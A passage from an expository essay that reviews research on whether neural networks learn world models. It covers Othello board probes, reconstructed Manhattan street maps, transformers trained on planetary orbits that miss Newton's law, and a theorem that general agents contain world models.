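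It is less clear whether such a model will build the structure whenever it needs to. Luo and colleagues instructed the agent to measure the picture with code. o4-mini could choose whether to enlarge the pictures of five-legged dogs and similar oddities, and it usually didn't. A model also has to detect when a quick look isn't enough, which is itself a relevance problem. Measuring is also slow, and the agent typically took about ten minutes per picture, far too long for a car approaching a flooded road.

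### The bitter lesson

The other main reply is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. In computer vision, for example, researchers wrote programs that searched for edges or for shapes made of cylinders, but networks that learned their own features from large amounts of data later did much better. The CYC project also fits this pattern. According to Scientific American, Sutton thinks that the lesson still applies and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part to today's AI is "probably a mistake".

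The history is a strong argument against writing down everything a machine should know about boxes and tables, but a weaker one against all built-in structure. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. This builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. That assumption has lasted because it is general. The assumption that the world consists of separate objects that persist over time might be general enough to last too.

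Brenden Lake, the first author of the 2016 paper, has since co-written a more favourable assessment of networks. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks do several things that once seemed to require symbols, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and learning a rule from a few examples. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, report symbol-like structure inside ordinary trained language models. But Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that language models learn from trillions of words, while people need perhaps 10 to 100 million. Built-in assumptions may therefore still affect how much data a learner needs, even if enough data can replace them.

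FlipTest gives Sutton's side little support so far, since bigger video models were barely better, though three Cosmos models are a small sample. Luo and colleagues suggest training on minimal pairs, so that a model learns to distinguish scenes that look alike but have different futures. That experiment could be more decisive. If a video model trained on boxes and pipes also got seesaws right, it would have learned to read the state without anyone programming in an explicit representation. If it improved only on boxes and pipes, Marcus would have a much stronger case.

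## Planetary orbits: does accurate prediction produce a world model?

The video models that failed with boxes on desks were poor predictors, so their failure doesn't show what a good predictor would have learned. Planetary orbits are a cleaner test because a neural network can predict them almost perfectly and physicists know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His rules predict where a planet will be, but little else. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that these laws also apply to cannonballs and tides. A network trained to predict orbits might learn something like Kepler's rules, something like Newton's laws, or neither.

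### Predicting the murderer's name

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a detective novel to argue that good enough prediction requires understanding. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer. Word frequencies help little in predicting that name, so a system that often gets it right must have worked out something about the clues and the characters. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a similar argument.

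The general argument is that training that keeps lowering prediction error should eventually favour a model of what produced the texts, because such a model can cover all future texts, which no list of past texts can do. LeCun accepts much of this argument for video, as long as the system predicts abstract representations rather than pixels.

Critics answer that a network could instead learn many heuristics, rules that each work in some circumstances. Together, these might predict very well without amounting to a world model. On familiar data, a network with heuristics would behave like one with a world model, so a test to distinguish them has to use unfamiliar problems.

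### A board inside a network

The best early evidence for Sutskever's side came from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line and flip them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of the squares played. They did not give the model the rules or a picture of the board.

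In new games, the trained network chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any of the games that began with it. That network's error rate on games it had never encountered was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the board from the network's internal numbers. A linear probe misread more than 20% of the squares, but a slightly more complex one misread only 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probe had failed. The network recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe worked too.

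To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the network uses its record of the board to predict moves.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models and argued that all of them had learned the layout of the board. Trained on all the random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves at once, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. After training on championship games, it was between 22% and 37%.

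### Manhattan with a detour

Counting legal moves can be a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the grid, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns take so long to fill.

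The main experiment turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "east, north", and trained networks to predict the next direction. Nearly every turn the networks chose was possible, and one network found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from a network's internal numbers in over 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that a network's routes implied. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. So the network's mistakes were not just random departures from an accurate internal map.

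The networks also had to cope with detours, which replaced some of their turns with other possible ones at random. The share of rides that still reached the destination by a valid route was:

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The first network is brittle compared with a human driver with a map, who would barely notice one wrong turn in a hundred. The second was trained on routes that went everywhere, including many impractical ones, and it handled wrong turns far better. Its map was still incoherent, because when two routes led to the same place, it often allowed different continuations even though the streets ahead were the same.

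### From orbits to forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the data.

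Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this law in order to predict orbits, it should need only a few examples to learn to output the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it extra training on our own solar system, with the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

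They then trained it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 more. The training data included two correct answers from each test system, so the masses were in effect settled and only the distance varied. To find out what law the network's answers followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the answers:

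| | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but in three of the five formulas distance has no effect. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

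Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This is slightly misleading, because one network produced all the answers. If those answers followed no simple law, the search would fit the irregularities in each sample and so produce different formulas. Under either explanation, the network's answers don't follow Newton's law.

The researchers also tested three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text must have included Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. But the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise the problem as well as solve it. Newer models have also since replaced all three.

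### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail a single task by chance, so Vafa and colleagues devised a general test. It examines a network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule the network tends to learn from only a few examples. A network with a world model should tend to learn rules about the states of that world.

Their simplest world is a row of positions, which MIT's article compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. A network learns to predict the calls without ever receiving the frog's position. The test then works as follows:

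1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 lists of calls and mark each with the label of the pad where the frog ends up.
3. Train a copy of the network to predict these labels.
4. Have it label new lists of calls.
5. Repeat all this 100 times with new random labels.
6. Check whether lists that end on the same pad get the same label, and whether lists that end on different pads often get different ones.

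For example, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second pad. A network that has learned about pads should give them the same label every time, whatever the label is. "Right, right" ends on the third pad, so over many repetitions its label should match theirs only about half the time. Both checks are necessary because a network that labels everything 0 would pass the first check.

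The transformer's scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no information, were:

| | Same state, same label | Different states, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five pads, before learning the calls | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five pads, after | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, before learning the moves | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, after | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict Othello moves left one score unchanged and lowered the other. In the frog task, the network did better with only two or three pads. On five pads, an older kind of network called an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. An LSTM reads a list one item at a time and carries a running summary forward, which suits keeping track of the frog.

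For orbits, a state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the researchers used random formulas of these quantities in place of labels. The transformer's outputs were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

These results need not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that the network represents the board. Their experiments tested whether the network uses the board to choose moves, while this one tests whether it relies on the board when learning something else. Vafa and colleagues found signs that it relies instead on which next moves are legal. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers trained one network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same moves as the right one.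 The network had recovered "enough of" the board to play legally. That may be all its training required, because it can reread the whole list of moves at every turn and work out a square only when it matters.

Another result in the same study is more favourable to prediction. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify whether black or white had more discs on the board. One that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. So it had learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves that was useful for a new task, even though it did badly when given only 100 training examples.

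### Three changes to the transformer

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit network had missed Newton's law and tested whether three small changes would help.

Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the earlier network each bin as a word rather than a number. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two words, so the network had to learn from data which places were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. A network without accurate distances can hardly work out a force that depends on distance, so they gave the transformer continuous coordinates instead.

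This let small errors build up, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, and the predicted planet could crash into its star or fly off to infinity. The second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training, taught the network to recover from slight errors.

With these two changes the network predicted orbits well but still had no precise record of the force. The third change was to let it use only the last two positions. The reason comes from Newton's laws, which for short steps of time Δt give approximately

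next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star. For example, suppose a planet moves at speed 1 in a circular orbit at distance 1 from a star, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0), it was at about (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration towards the star is 1, so the pull moves the planet by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199). This is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions can't extrapolate a curve from them, so it has to calculate the pull.

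Linear probes then tried to read two things from the networks, the force and the shape of the ellipse. The R² values were:

| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network encoded Newton's forces almost perfectly when it had a short window, but with a long one it encoded Kepler's ellipses, apparently fitting a curve to the planet's past positions and continuing it.

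### Is an ellipse a world model?

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the work, Liu argues that a network that has learned ellipses does have a world model, just not Newton's. People catch balls without solving Newton's equations, and several models can fit the same facts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly allows a world model to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

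This is a good objection to treating Newton's law as the only criterion for a world model, because a network that has learned the shape of an orbit has learned something much more orderly than a collection of heuristics. However, Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own improved network, so the result doesn't show that the earlier network contained them too.

An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions also predicts poorly once something disturbs the orbit. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law would give the planet's new path, while the ellipse would continue the old one. World models are useful for noticing anomalies partly because they can predict the effects of such changes. Liu acknowledges that the geometric approach fails for chaotic systems, whereas Newton's laws still apply.

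### Learning or built-in structure?

Both sides of the argument over built-in structure can cite this experiment as support. Nobody programmed in gravity, force or even the idea of a planet. The assumptions that nearby places are similar and that the recent past matters most are about as general as the ones behind convolution, which Sutton accepts. They are very different from the explicit rules about objects and causes that Marcus wants.

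The network needed some prior structure, and a summary of *From Kepler to Newton* written for general readers concludes that such structure may be essential for genuine scientific understanding. The choice of a two-position window is a particular problem for the view that accurate prediction is enough to produce a world model. The long window predicted orbits more accurately, so an engineer who cared only about prediction would have chosen it and got a Keplerian model. Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two positions.

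Liu and colleagues also used an easier set-up than the original. All their stars had the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position. In the earlier simulations the stars' masses differed, and a window of two positions would not have been enough. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how sharply its path is bending, which is needed to work out the star's mass. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether their network could learn to output forces from a few examples, the task the first network had failed.

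A defender of prediction could reply that orbits are too narrow a training set. Ellipses are enough to predict planets, so nothing in the data requires a network to learn more. For a network that also had to predict cannonballs, tides and colliding stars, Newton's laws would be the simpler solution. Liu lists more varied tasks as one way to get a network to learn Newton's laws, and the Manhattan network trained on random routes is a small example of variety helping. None of these studies has run the corresponding experiment with orbits, so the reply is plausible but not established.

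### A theorem about goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough variety of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, and that others can recover this model from the agent's choices.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, there is a fixed probability P that the next state is s′. A goal is a series of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent's chance of reaching any goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ for every such probability, with

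|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.8, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.06. For goals a hundred times as deep, it is at most 0.006.

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticking door ten times, and the door opens with a probability of 0.7 each time. Its goal is either to turn left first and then get at most r openings, or to turn right first and then get more than r. If r is 6, the probability of more than six openings is 65%, so a competent robot turns right. If r is 7, the probability of more than seven is 38%, so it turns left. An observer who raises r one step at a time will see the robot switch from right to left at 7, and can infer from these choices alone that the door opens about seven times in ten.

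The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. To open a door on its next move, a robot needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The orbit network is not an agent, and it was trained only to predict the next position, so its failure doesn't conflict with the theorem.

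The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the recovered model is less accurate when the agent randomises. The proof still requires that the environment's rules never change and that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes environments with irreversible events, such as a bomb exploding.

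The theorem also leaves out some of what people usually mean by a world model, because it shows that the information is present in an agent's choices but not that the agent plans with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A more serious problem for detecting anomalies is that the theorem guarantees very little about rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 times, then with the same n and δ as before the error may be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard without having learned anything about that event.

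The theorem is a convincing argument that engineers could not build a fully general agent without a world model. But it applies only to agents that are already good at a great variety of long tasks, so it does not imply that today's language models contain accurate world models. Testing is needed to determine whether a given system is such an agent.

### "It only learns correlations"

Training a language model to predict the next word doesn't establish that it does nothing else. People often assume otherwise and dismiss the whole question. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this mistake the "redescription fallacy", which confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Evolution shaped people by how many descendants they left, but people also do things other than reproduce, such as crosswords. The objective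 may still limit what a network learns, as the Othello boards suggest, so researchers have to examine the trained network itself.

Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for saying that a network represents something. Its internal state must carry information about the thing, and the network must use that information, so that changing the state changes the output accordingly. The Othello network meets both conditions. The evidence about Newton's forces comes only from linear probes, which test the first. To test the second, researchers would have to alter the encoded force and check whether the planet's predicted path changed accordingly.

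A stricter standard might require a world model to be coherent as a whole, which the Manhattan network's map was not. Another might require that the model let the system try out possible futures before acting, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that the Othello network does this. Much of the disagreement about whether networks have world models comes from people applying different standards to the same results.

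Heuristics and general rules can also exist in one network at different times. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to follow chains of assignments in computer programs, such as "a = 5, b = a". It began with shallow rules tied to particular content and later developed a general method that worked for any variable. They also cite language models with a general mechanism for logical arguments, which other parts of the network could override when an argument's conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. The five-legged dog may be a similar case, in which the right information was present but overridden.

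### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics provides strong evidence that a trained network can do more than recombine familiar answers. Millière and Buckner report that language models are increasingly good at advanced competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. Finding a proof requires selecting the few useful conclusions from endless correct ones. Dennett's robot R1D1 faced a similar difficulty and exploded while drawing correct but useless conclusions.

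A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of such reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct. A proof is a stricter test because the argument is the answer, and a single false step invalidates it.

But skill at proofs doesn't show that predicting text is enough. Millière and Buckner explain that text prediction is only the first stage in training a modern language model. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, and they train the most advanced models to write out their reasoning before answering. Skill at proofs is therefore better evidence for learning in general than for Sutskever's argument about prediction.

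Mathematics is also unusually free of the qualification problem because its axioms and definitions state everything a proof may depend on. No unstated condition can make a valid step fail. A self-driving car approaching a flooded road has no complete list of the conditions its plan depends on, and no checker to reject a bad plan before the car carries it out.
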